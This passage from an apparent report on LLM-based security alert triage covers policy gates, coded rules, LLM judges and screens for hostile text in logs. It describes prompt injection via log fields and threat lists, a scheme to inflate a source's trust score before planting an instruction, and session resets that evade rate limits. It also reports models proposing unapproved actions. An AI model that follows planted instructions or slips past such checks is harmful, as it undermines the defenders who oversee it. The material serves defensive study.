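Finally, a model may invent evidence, such as a failed login that is not in the logs. If the verdict happens to be right anyway, a test that scores only verdicts will count the answer as correct. Prompt injection is a different problem because the log entry exists but contains text an attacker planted. In Barnes's simulator, when the planted text fitted the incident, a planted name or address ended up in the model's commands in 15–25% of cases, depending on the model.

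### Real alerts and live use

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used alerts from a large company's SOC and took the analysts' decisions as the correct answers, so their results measure agreement with the analysts, who may be wrong. For each of four kinds of alert, they tuned written instructions for the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 alerts and tested the instructions on 150 later ones.

On 150 alerts about stolen Windows credentials, the model reached 87.3% accuracy using instructions from an existing tuning method, the same score it would have received for closing every alert. It escalated only 49% of the alerts that the analysts considered threats.

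During tuning, the researchers' own method rejected any instructions that caused the model to miss a threat. On later alerts, the model still escalated every threat in three of the four categories, but only 81% in the fourth, which covered suspicious programs. A perfect result on one month's alerts therefore did not guarantee a perfect result on the next month's. Because the method favored caution, the model also closed fewer than half of the harmless credential alerts, as calculated from the published scores.

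Companies' figures for live products mostly measure volume, such as SentinelOne's 8,500 investigations a day. Help Net Security reports that more than a third of SentinelOne's eligible customers run these investigations, but the announcement does not give the number that let the product respond without approval. Sophos, which manages security for more than 60,000 customers, told PCQuest that autonomous functions review and close more than half of the cases in its managed service. Closing a case is a decision made without a person, and the figure does not show how many of those decisions were right.

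Simbian claims 95% accuracy in production, according to SecurityBrief US. At a company with 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts, that would be less accurate than closing every alert as harmless, which would be right 99.9% of the time. A buyer can't tell whether 95% is good without knowing the tool's precision, its recall and the share of alerts that are real attacks.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with no errors does not show that a tool makes none. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the error rate:

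(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

When a tool makes no errors in n test cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, an error-free test would happen less than 5% of the time. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that a tool errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

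*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for an LLM agent on six invented alerts. Six cases are too few for the approximation, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 39% on the agent's error rate. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 50 harmless alerts, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, or nearly 600 false alarms a day at the company with 10,000 alerts a day.

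The rule assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand alerts from one attacker's scan may amount to little more than one case, because a tool that gets the first right will probably get the others right too. In the main test by Tsegai and colleagues, one detection rule raised 187 of the 225 attack alerts.

A check must also use the right kind of cases. Suppose a SOC checks 3,000 randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no missed attack. This puts the share of attacks among its closed alerts below about 1 in 1,000. But if only 1 in 1,000 alerts is a real attack, a tool that closes every alert, and so misses every attack, would still pass this check about one time in twenty. Testing the tool on known attacks takes far fewer cases. If it catches 60 independent attacks without a miss, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 5%.

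## How does a rule-based check decide whether a recommended action may run?

A policy gate compares each part of a recommendation with records the model cannot change. The model recommends isolating the server that began opening connections at two in the morning. The gate must confirm that isolation is a permitted kind of action, the server exists, the cited evidence is real, and the company's rules allow isolating this server.

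### From form to command

The model fills in a typed form, in which each field accepts only one kind of value. The form below is simplified from one Addington designed for Agent-Lock, the gate he describes in his workshop paper.

```
action:    isolate_host
target:    SRV-0412
reason:    "Contacted 340 machines in ten minutes, none in the past 30 days"
evidence:  EDR record 5592
undo:      release_host
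```

The gate first checks that the form is complete and that `isolate_host` is on a fixed list of actions. Agent-Lock's list includes isolating a computer, blocking an address, revoking a user's access, stopping a program and changing an access list. Barbieri and colleagues also restrict their model to a catalogue of actions. If the model's output contains an action outside the list, such as deleting a server's logs, the gate rejects it at this step.

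The target must have the right format and appear in the company's inventory. This catches machines that the model has invented. It also catches text such as "SRV-0412; shutdown", which a poorly written program might run as two commands. It does not catch a target that is real but wrong. In the test by Cadet and colleagues, GPT-4 named an infected computer's account instead of the employee's, and both accounts existed.

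Next, the gate looks up the target in the company's records. The asset inventory gives its tier, from 0 for the most critical systems to 3 for the least. Identity records show whether an account belongs to an administrator, an ordinary employee or a program. Change tickets and the maintenance calendar show approved work. Here, these records show that SRV-0412 is a Tier 0 domain controller and that an administrator has a ticket to run a new inventory tool on it at two o'clock. The ticket may explain the connections, but an attacker who has read the calendar could also choose that hour, so the ticket justifies asking a person but not closing the alert.

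The gate then requests record 5592 from the EDR system and confirms that it exists, is recent and concerns SRV-0412. It has to fetch the record itself because the model wrote the evidence field. *CyberLLM* (2026), a design for defending vehicles, is stricter and requires every input behind an action to come from an authenticated source. Neither check establishes that the evidence supports the conclusion, because record 5592 may accurately describe a harmless scan.

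With these facts the gate applies its rules. In plain notation, three of them might read:

```
BLOCK     if the evidence record is missing or concerns another machine
ESCALATE  if the action is disruptive and the target is Tier 0 or unknown
ALLOW     if the action is isolate_host, the target is Tier 2 or 3, and
          the gate has had fewer than 5 other isolation requests this hour
```

If several rules apply, the gate applies the strictest verdict. If none applies, the gate escalates the request, so nothing runs by default. The second rule covers the login server, so the request goes to the analyst on duty with the change ticket attached. If the form had named an employee's laptop in Tier 3, the third rule would have let the isolation run immediately.

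For an allowed action, a separate program builds the command from a template, such as "isolate" followed by a machine identifier from the inventory, so no text from the model reaches the machine. Some jobs don't fit a template and need a script, such as reading several logs and then restarting a service. In *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes its software for such scripts. A script can access the computer only through listed operations, and the software checks each one against the rules when the script calls it.

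The facts can change between the check's verdict and the action, especially if a person takes an hour to approve the action. The system in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* therefore checks its list of protected addresses when it first processes the alert and again just before it changes the firewall.

Finally, the gate logs the form, its lookup results, the verdict and the rule version. The lookup results matter because the inventory may have changed by the time someone asks why the gate treated SRV-0412 as a Tier-0 machine.

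### Policy as code

Policy-as-code keeps these rules in separate files, written in a language made for rules, so that the security team can read, test and change them without modifying the software that calls the EDR system.

The open-source program Open Policy Agent can run this kind of check. According to Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, its rules use `input`, the facts that arrive with a question, and `data`, the facts the program already holds in memory. In a SOC, the model's form would be the input and a copy of the asset inventory would be the data. The answer can be any structured value, so a rule can return "escalate" with a reason.

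Cedar, a language that AWS developed, answers only allow or deny. The Tier-0 rule could look like this in Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"isolate_host", resource)
when { context.tier == 0 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request. Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule covers, and a single `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. A SOC that wants escalation has to add it outside Cedar, for example by sending every denial for a Tier-0 machine to an analyst.

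The tier in this rule has to come from the inventory, because a manipulated model could label a domain controller tier 2. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses a shop's discount rule to illustrate the difference between trusted values and values the model supplies. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model, so the rule can only restrict the quantity to acceptable values.

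AWS's Cedar-based gate became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It sits between an AI agent and its tools, outside the agent's own code. When the agent requests its list of tools, the gate leaves out those that the rules would always block.

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so software can translate a set of Cedar rules into a mathematical formula and examine every possible request instead of a sample. It can find a `permit` that can never apply, or one that a `forbid` completely cancels. It can also show whether an edit makes the rules more permissive. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's rule permits bulk discounts except on limited editions, and someone adds a condition to the exception that the order must exceed 200 items. The new rule permits discounts that the old one did not,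 even though the added condition looks like a restriction, because it narrows the exception.

It is uncertain how many of a SOC's rules could take this form, but other fields provide some figures. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the written requirements for three kinds of AI agent: an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The share that code could enforce was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense, such as what counts as an explicit request.

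When the agents had the requirements only in their prompt, they broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the task. With the checks in place they broke none, but this was true by definition, since the checks refused exactly what the researchers counted as violations. Hong and colleagues also found that the checks did not reduce the agents' success rates. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% with the voice assistant and from 68% to 70% for the airline. A refused agent received an explanation, and the researchers suggest that it often used this to find a permitted way to finish.

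### Checks over a series of actions

A series of actions can do harm even if each action is harmless on its own. Suppose a branch office sends its logs to the SOC through two gateways, both in Tier 2. The model finds suspicious activity on one gateway and isolates it, and the logs continue through the other. Twenty minutes later it isolates the second gateway on equally good evidence, and the SOC stops receiving the branch office's logs. A gate that checks one request at a time would allow both isolations. Addington describes a deliberate version, in which an attacker gets the agent to stop a machine's monitoring program and then change the machine's access rules.

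In Agent-Lock's design, the gate escalates if an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in less than 60 seconds. An agent that acts every 21 seconds never triggers this rate limit, though it takes about 170 actions an hour. The design therefore also has budgets, which limit the number of disruptive actions on each machine or account over a longer period. A SOC would also need a limit on the total across all machines and accounts, because an agent could isolate 100 machines once each without exceeding any machine's budget.

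A budget can also block a correct response. If ransomware is spreading across 40 laptops, a limit of five isolations an hour leaves 35 of them connected. When the limit is reached, the gate should alert a person and not just refuse, so the rules above send the sixth request to an analyst.

For the two gateways, Agent-Lock's design uses a reachability check. The gate keeps a map of the connections that the monitoring and login systems depend on. Before it allows an action, it removes the affected machine or connection from the map and tests whether the SOC can still reach each of those systems. The first isolation passes, but the second fails. If the map passes at the start and the gate allows only actions that leave it passing, it will still pass after any number of allowed actions. This holds only if the map is accurate and includes actions still in progress, and if nobody else disconnects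 something in the meantime.

Cedar cannot express such rules because it evaluates only the current request. Dogwood, an extension that AWS released as open source in 2026, adds conditions about earlier events, such as whether an event happened in the past hour, how many times it happened, or what the amounts involved add up to. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lets an agent transfer money only to an account it looked up earlier in the same session. A SOC could likewise permit isolating a machine only if the EDR system had returned a record on it within the past hour. The models in Barnes's simulator often acted without looking up the target first, and a rule like this would have blocked those actions.

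Such a rule can fail if it counts completed actions instead of requests. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The isolation rule above counts requests for the same reason.

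Another weakness is the limited history a rule can check. In AWS's product, the counts cover only one session, and the software that calls the gate supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that such a rate limit is not a security control against a determined caller, who can start a new session to reset the count. A SOC could have the same problem without an attacker. If it opens a new session for every alert, 50 false alarms can isolate 50 computers while no session records more than one isolation. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back at most 24 hours, and changing one of these rules ends the active sessions and erases their history, so a team that tightened its rules during an incident would lose its counts.

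InfoQ reports that rules that depend on past events lose the formal analysis that makes Cedar attractive, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. These rules also need an event log with reliable timestamps and authenticated entries, because anyone who can add or remove events can change the verdict.

### The Agent-Lock experiment

Addington designed Agent-Lock with three stages. The first removes instruction-like text from log fields that outsiders can write to, the second checks single actions, and the third checks series of actions. He tested only the checks on single actions, so there is no evidence yet of how well the budgets and the reachability check work.

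He took network traffic from Bot-IoT, a public collection of recorded attacks, and added invented SOC records to make 50 cases. Twenty were clear threats, 15 were unusual but harmless events, ten had prompt injections in their logs, and five had logs forged to implicate the company's own systems. GPT-4 handled each case five times with no gate, with a check of the form alone, and with Agent-Lock.

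| | No gate | Form check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threats: correct action carried out | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmless events: wrong or destructive action | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Injections and forged logs: wrong or destructive action | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The form check made little difference because a harmful request can be well formed. The full gate stopped every violation and wrongly rejected 6% of the valid actions. It added 54 milliseconds on average, while the model took two to five seconds to answer.

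Only the 15 injections and forged logs tested the gate against deception, and running the same log five times does not produce five independent cases. By the calculation used earlier for error-free tests, finding no violations in 15 cases is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 18%. Addington also wrote both the rules and the cases, so the test could hardly include a danger he had not thought of.

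When he switched off the check on where the evidence came from, 8 of the 10 injections succeeded, which does not fit the other results. Those 8 alone are more than half of the 15 deceptive cases, yet the violation rate in those cases was only 22% with no gate at all. Removing one check should not make a gate worse than no gate, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

If the result is right, the evidence check provided most of the protection against injections. However, the sample version in the paper is weak. It covers only blocking addresses and examines only the first piece of evidence on the form. It also takes the source's name from the form and looks up how far the SOC trusts that source, so planted text that told the model to cite the EDR system would pass.

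The trust scores themselves change with experience. If τ is a source's score and η sets how fast the gate learns, then after each incident

new τ = (1 − η)τ + η if the evidence proved good, and (1 − η)τ if it proved bad.

Addington shows that bad outcomes can only make the gate stricter. But good outcomes make it more lenient. With an invented starting score of 0.5, η = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8, a source passes after nine good outcomes in a row. An attacker who controls a log field could use it to set off nine small, genuine alarms and then plant an instruction in the tenth.

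### What the safety proof guarantees

Addington also proves that Agent-Lock will never carry out a disruptive action on a Tier-0 asset if an attacker has manipulated at most one log record. The gate executes only what its rules allow, and one rule blocks every disruptive action whose target is in Tier 0. That rule does not use the logs, so tampering with them cannot change its result.

By this reasoning, the guarantee would hold even if an attacker manipulated every log. It does depend on the tier labels being correct, the attacker being unable to change the labels or the gate's code, and the tools carrying out the gate's commands exactly. It also covers only the gate's own commands. A gate in front of a language model would not have prevented the isolations that IanFlood complained about, because the EDR product triggered them itself.

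Agent-Lock's rule returns "block" instead of "escalate", and the gate pages a person only when the verdict is "escalate". During a real attack on the domain controller, the model would receive an error message and the analyst might not find out. Changing the verdict to "escalate" would keep the useful part of the guarantee, that no disruptive action on a Tier-0 asset runs without a person's approval.

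Stale labels are probably the most common reason the guarantee fails. Agent-Lock sensibly treats a machine missing from the inventory as Tier 0, but it has no protection against an old label. Suppose an administrator turns a Tier-2 server into a domain controller because another has failed. Agent-Lock copies the inventory every hour and caches tier labels for up to 60 minutes, so the gate may still allow isolation of the new domain controller almost two hours after the administrator updates the inventory. If the administrator never updates it, the label stays wrong. Open Policy Agent can instead fetch the label at the moment of the decision, which removes the copying delay but makes the gate depend on the inventory system being available.

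A missing rule is harder to notice. Addington's proof counts four actions as disruptive: isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing an access list. The sample code in the same paper covers only the first two, so if an agent tried to revoke the account that a domain controller's services run under, the sample rule would return "allow". Blocking the domain controller's address at the firewall is not among the four, though it would affect employees trying to log in much as isolation would. A model that retries after a refusal, as the agents did in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, may find such an alternative without bad intent.

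Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, which protects against actions that nobody considered. This default doesn't help if somebody has written a broad permission and forgotten an exception. Addington recommends that teams propose new rules after each incident, have a colleague review them, and test them on archived cases before they take effect. Emergency rules would expire automatically.

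An action can satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. Suppose the payroll server, in Tier 2, contacts several hundred machines on the last day of the month to send out payslips. The model recommends isolation, the EDR record is genuine, no ticket covers the server, and the hour's budget is untouched. The gate allows the isolation, and the payslips don't go out. Most of the wrong actions in Barnes's simulator were presumably of this kind, valid commands against harmless targets. A gate does more to limit the damage from each mistake than to reduce the number of mistakes.

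The check has even less effect on a recommendation to do nothing, because closing an alert doesn't change any machine. A SOC can add `close_alert` to the vocabulary and write rules for it, such as escalating any closure when the model's searches found no records. In the main test by Tsegai and colleagues, that rule would have caught many of the missed attacks, but more than four in five of the closures it would have sent to analysts were correct.

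### Rules that decide before the model is called

In Agent-Lock, the model chooses the action and the rules can only stop it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* describes a system for schools and universities in which a rule engine runs before any model. The engine reads the alert's category and frequency, sets the severity, and selects the playbook. The system may block the address immediately if the alert is high-severity. It sends medium-severity alerts to an administrator and puts low-severity ones on a watchlist, where repeated activity can raise their severity.

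A small language model running on the organisation's own computer then explains the alert and suggests what to investigate. It cannot change the severity, the playbook or the firewall. A validator replaces any statement that the evidence does not support. If the model fails, the administrator gets a prewritten text for that category of alert.

If the system crashes while changing the firewall, it checks for the expected firewall rule on restart instead of repeating the playbook, because the change may already have gone through. If the rule is there, it closes the case. If it can't tell whether the rule is there, it marks the case `SAFETY_HOLD` and leaves it to a person. It records an administrator's approval separately from the result, since the firewall may fail to carry out an approved change.

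In 30 test cases at the boundaries between severity levels, the engine always chose the severity and playbook that its table prescribed. This shows that the code follows the table, but the test didn't check whether the table is right. The researchers had set its thresholds for the experiment without using long-term traffic from a real network. To measure what the model added, they ran ten invented alerts three times each, with and without the model. The rules and prewritten texts alone met all the validity criteria in all 30 runs. With the model, the output met them in 18 of 30 runs, the validator had to intervene in every run, and the analysis took about 38 seconds longer.

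The model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in most of the tests described earlier. The scoring measured whether the output followed set rules, and no analyst judged whether the explanations were useful. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about larger models or unfamiliar alerts, where the researchers expect a model to help more. For alerts that already have a playbook, they recommend leaving the model out by default.

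Putting the rules first also makes the choice of response consistent, which a gate cannot do. The rule engine chooses the same playbook for the same alert every time, whereas Agent-Lock's outcome still varies when the model's request varies between runs. The drawback is limited coverage, because the prototype recognises only four categories of alert: denial of service, password guessing, exploits and suspicious scans. It would probably classify the login server's connections as a scan and choose a response based on how many there were, without taking the inventory tool into account.

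## Can the prompt, or a second model, do the checking instead?

A policy gate needs an accurate inventory, a typed form and people who maintain its rules. It would be much less work to write "get a person's approval before isolating a Tier-0 machine" into the model's instructions, or to give that sentence to a second model that approves or rejects each recommendation. Models can also try to apply rules that code can't express, such as the 33 of 126 requirements that Hong and colleagues could not turn into checks. But the outcome then depends on how a model interprets the rule in each case.

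### Policy in the prompt

Barbieri and colleagues tested the first option on 200 closed incidents from the financial-sector SOC. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each drafted two response plans per incident, one with the SOC's rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans. The models chose from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outgoing address and restoring a machine. Both prompts marked the actions that needed approval, and the prompt with the rules also gave a reason for each rule.

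A rule engine, written in ordinary code, then checked every plan. It had three types of rule, each with its own repair.

| Type | Rule in the study | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory action | Isolate the machine if its logs show a specific sign of remote control by an attacker | Insert the missing action |
| Required order | Collect evidence before restoring a machine | Insert evidence collection first |
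| Approval | Restore or isolate a machine only with approval | Remove the action if the case file shows no approval |

Suppose a plan's only step is to restore a machine. The engine adds an evidence collection step, then removes the restoration because it finds no approval for it, leaving only evidence collection. It records both repairs and the rule that required each.

The same policy text moved the two models in opposite directions.

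| Plans with at least one violation | Rules not in prompt | Rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Nearly all of Claude's increase came from proposals to restore a machine without approval, which rose from 65 when the prompt left out the rules to 173 when it included them. Its unapproved isolations went from 8 to 9. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because three repeats of the whole experiment produced between 422 and 435 unapproved restorations across both models, close to the 431 in the main run.

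Barbieri and colleagues do not identify the cause. A rule about restoring machines may have made that action more prominent. The output format may also have contributed, since the models returned a list of action names and apparently could not write "restore, once approved". According to the prompt, an analyst would review the plan, so some violations may have been reasonable suggestions that the models could not express in that format.

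The rule engine removed 466 unapproved actions, and the plans still contained as many of the analysts' own steps as before. The engine's design guarantees compliance because it removes every unapproved action. The preserved coverage is almost as automatic. The engine removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations, exactly as many of each as the models proposed and the analysts had not carried out. Deleting a step that is missing from the analysts' plan can't reduce the share of that plan the model covers.

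The analysts' plans for the same incidents had no violations, but the researchers had no approval logs. They inferred approvals from a table that maps each task in the case file to one of the five actions. No task was mapped to restoration, so the analysts' plans could not be flagged under the rule the models broke most often.

Only the approval rules applied, because no incident showed the sign that triggers the mandatory rule and no plan triggered the ordering rule. In a separate check with 14 actions and 18 draft rules, 17 of the rules applied to at least some incidents and the engine carried out its other repairs, but the comparison between models does not include those results.

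The engine can also keep an unapproved action and mark it for a person to decide. With the rules in the prompt, 67% of the actions in Claude's plans matched the analysts' when the engine marked unapproved actions, compared with 93% when it removed them. Marking gives the analyst more suggestions to read, but the engine no longer removes justified restorations from the plan.

Policy text helped far more in another experiment. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in simulated business systems, using requests designed to lead it into breaking rules, such as a transfer above a permitted amount. Without the policy in its prompt, the model did not know the rules and broke one or more in 98.5% of these episodes. With the policy, it broke rules in 14.8% of them and refused about 9% of harmless requests.

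The wording of a rule can also affect how often a model follows it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested written policies for AI agents that write software. Claude Opus 5 complied with 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of conditional ones, and adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, complied less than 1.5% of the time however the instructions were worded. Most SOC rules are conditional, because whether an action is acceptable depends on the target.

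Even a model that follows its instructions can't apply a rule without the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that shares an onboarding folder with a new engineer while the personnel department is temporarily keeping a restricted document there. Nothing in the folder marks the document as restricted. In 60 cases of this kind, five models each carried out between 54 and 59 forbidden actions. A check with access to the organisation's records judged 93.0% of cases correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that looked only at content. Wu and Gong built both the records and the check, so the conditions were favourable. Similarly, a prompt that forbids isolating Tier-0 machines won't protect the login server, SRV-0412, if the model doesn't know that it is one.

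*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. It describes them as useful for guiding a model towards a suitable plan, but recommends a hard control for any rule concrete enough to have one. Prompt rules and hard controls work well together, since a model given the rules should make fewer requests that the gate has to refuse. Claude's result in the SOC experiment shows that a team should measure this effect with its own model, and again when the model changes.

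### A second model as judge

Barbieri and colleagues rejected using an LLM as the checker, without testing one, because it would add a second source of variable verdicts. Shang and colleagues tested several LLM checkers, giving each the policy, the user's request, the proposed action and the state of the system before the action. The table shows their main results, with the prompted agent for comparison.

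| Who applied the policy | Episodes with a violation let through | Harmless episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself (Claude Sonnet 5) | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a model built for policy checks | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

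A separate judge was therefore not necessarily better than telling the agent the policy. Training the Qwen model on examples cut the violations it missed by more than half, but the trained model also blocked twice as many harmless episodes, so part of the improvement came from being stricter. The judges in this test reviewed proposals from an agent that had not seen the policy, so the test did not measure how well a judge would work with an agent that had.

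The researchers also discarded any test case on which their own code gave no definite verdict, so a coded check could decide all the cases that remained. They trained a judge for policies that nobody has turned into code, and they note that an organisation with a complete coded check can use that check directly.

Some rules are much harder for an LLM to judge. *PROBE* (2026) describes a system that searches for policy violations by AI agents. For four of its policies, an LLM judge decided whether a violation had occurred. Two people labelled 208 of these cases and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the judge matched them in only 39.6%. The researchers had also used the judge's verdicts to train the searching model. Under one training method, the number of violations the judge reported for one policy rose from 133 to 302, and a coded check confirmed none of them. A SOC that trains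 its model on a judge's approvals could end up with recommendations that the judge approves but that still break the rules.

### Shared blind spots

A second model helps most when it catches the first model's mistakes. Its agreement is weaker evidence if the two models often make the same mistakes. The reviewing agents that Tsegai and colleagues used were probably worth having overall, but in one case they agreed with an incorrect closure.

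Suppose each of two models wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same harmful action only 1% of the time. If p is the error rate of each model and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Two studies provide realistic values of ρ. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 model-and-prompt combinations that judged product data for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. The last column below applies their correlations to the invented 10% error rate.

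| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors | Both approve a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different model families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Same model family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on average (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

With the correlation in the last row, a second judge lowers the share of harmful actions approved from 10% to 6%. If the two judges' errors were independent, the share would fall to 1%. Neither study used security recommendations, so the correlation in a SOC could be higher or lower.

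Adding more judges runs into a limit. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could exceed about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been correct 99.99% of the time.

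The majority vote was right on 72.0% of sentence pairs, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one whose models make independent errors. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may come from doubtful answers in the key. Ambiguous alerts could have the same effect in a SOC.

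Choosing a second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying design, and *SynthAVE*'s figures also show a benefit from switching model families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models from Google (0.40). The three models in the last row of the table were each right in 91–93% of cases, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

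Weaker models' mistakes were more independent. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Suppose one model wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions and a second judge approves 34%. With a correlation of 0.07, both would approve about 4.4%. That is slightly better than the 6.0% for two strong models, but the weak judge would probably also reject many good recommendations. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors.

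Code is a more useful check because its errors have different causes from the model's. A lookup in the asset inventory can be wrong because a label is old, but the model's misreading of a log doesn't affect that label.

### Hostile text in logs

Instructions planted in the evidence can make both models fail, because a judge often reads the same evidence as the model it checks. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can plant them in public lists of malicious addresses as well as in log fields. An attacker submits an address with an instruction in its description, and the text stays in the list until an ordinary alert makes the SIEM look up that address.

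Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues tested a screen for such text in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026). Their proxy, a program that sits between the SOC's software and its model, uses the NeMo Guardrails toolkit to make two extra model calls. The first checks whether the incoming log contains an instruction and not just a record of an attack. A log that fails this check never reaches the main model. The second checks the main model's answer for private data before the proxy returns it.

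The team ran 200 hostile texts and 1,000 harmless log lines through several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Hostile texts detected | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 s |
| Full proxy | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s |
| Fixed rules, then full proxy | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 s |
| Small model decides what the proxy sees | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 s |

The proxy and the SOC analyst used the same 14-billion-parameter model, so the improvement did not come from a second model. It probably came from the more detailed instructions for the proxy's check, which included looking for encoded text.

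The hostile texts also differed from the attack a SOC would fear most, a short instruction written to resemble an administrator's note. Of the 200 texts, 150 came from general collections of prompts that ask AI models for harmful content and were placed inside realistic log entries. The other 50 were disguised versions. A short instruction of that kind may be much harder to notice than a request for harmful content, which looks out of place in a server log.

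The 14-second delay matters less when checking a few proposed actions than when checking every alert. One machine that handled alerts one at a time would need about 39 hours to process the 10,000 that arrive in a day. In the cascade that used less computation, a small model screened each text and passed only suspicious ones to the proxy, so the hostile texts it missed went straight to the main model. Detection returned to 95.0% when the proxy also checked the texts the small model considered harmless, but this took more model calls than sending every text directly to the proxy.

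The fixed rules caught all 50 disguised texts without a model call or a false alarm, but the researchers had written the rules to undo exactly those disguises. In a prototype by Gazani and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the proxy, a rule layer caught only 3 of 20 planted texts, while model-based checks caught 18. With only 20 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the model-based detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. They report no false-alarm rate.

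A blocked log still needs attention, because an attacker could plant suspicious text just to keep the model from analysing an alert. The same prototype handles this by raising a separate high-severity alert whenever a check blocks something. Its check on the model's answer is weaker, because it uses a model to decide whether the proposed action is on the approved list, which a few lines of code could do without error.

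Koutidis and colleagues also ran a live exercise with simulated attacks on a test machine. Their model picks from a closed vocabulary, and code checks each proposal. The model proposed 41 actions from 54 alerts. None ran, because the system required manual approval for all 41. During a password-guessing attack, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. When an attacker ran a malicious program, it correctly proposed stopping a program but took the target from the wrong field. The value had the wrong format, so the code would have rejected the command.

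In the third scenario, an attacker used a valid account. The model proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the account. The researchers count this as contained because blocking an address is on the permitted list. The list limited the harm, but nothing in the system corrected the choice, and an attacker with a working password could return from another address. The format check has a similar weakness, since it would accept a well-formed number that belonged to the wrong program.

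### A judge that can only tighten

In *CyberLLM*, the design for vehicles, a second model can stop an action that the fixed rules in code allow, but cannot release one that they refuse. The code first checks that the system's objective is permitted, that the kind of action suits it, that the inputs come from authenticated sources and that the action writes only to trusted destinations. The second model then receives the objective, the action and the context, and assesses whether the action serves the objective.

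If planted text causes the judge to rate isolating the login server as safe, the fixed rule still requires a person to approve it. More generally, if the code lets through 5% of harmful actions, the code and the judge together let through at most 5%, however badly the judge performs. But if the judge could also overrule the code's refusals, one successful deception could release any action in the vocabulary.

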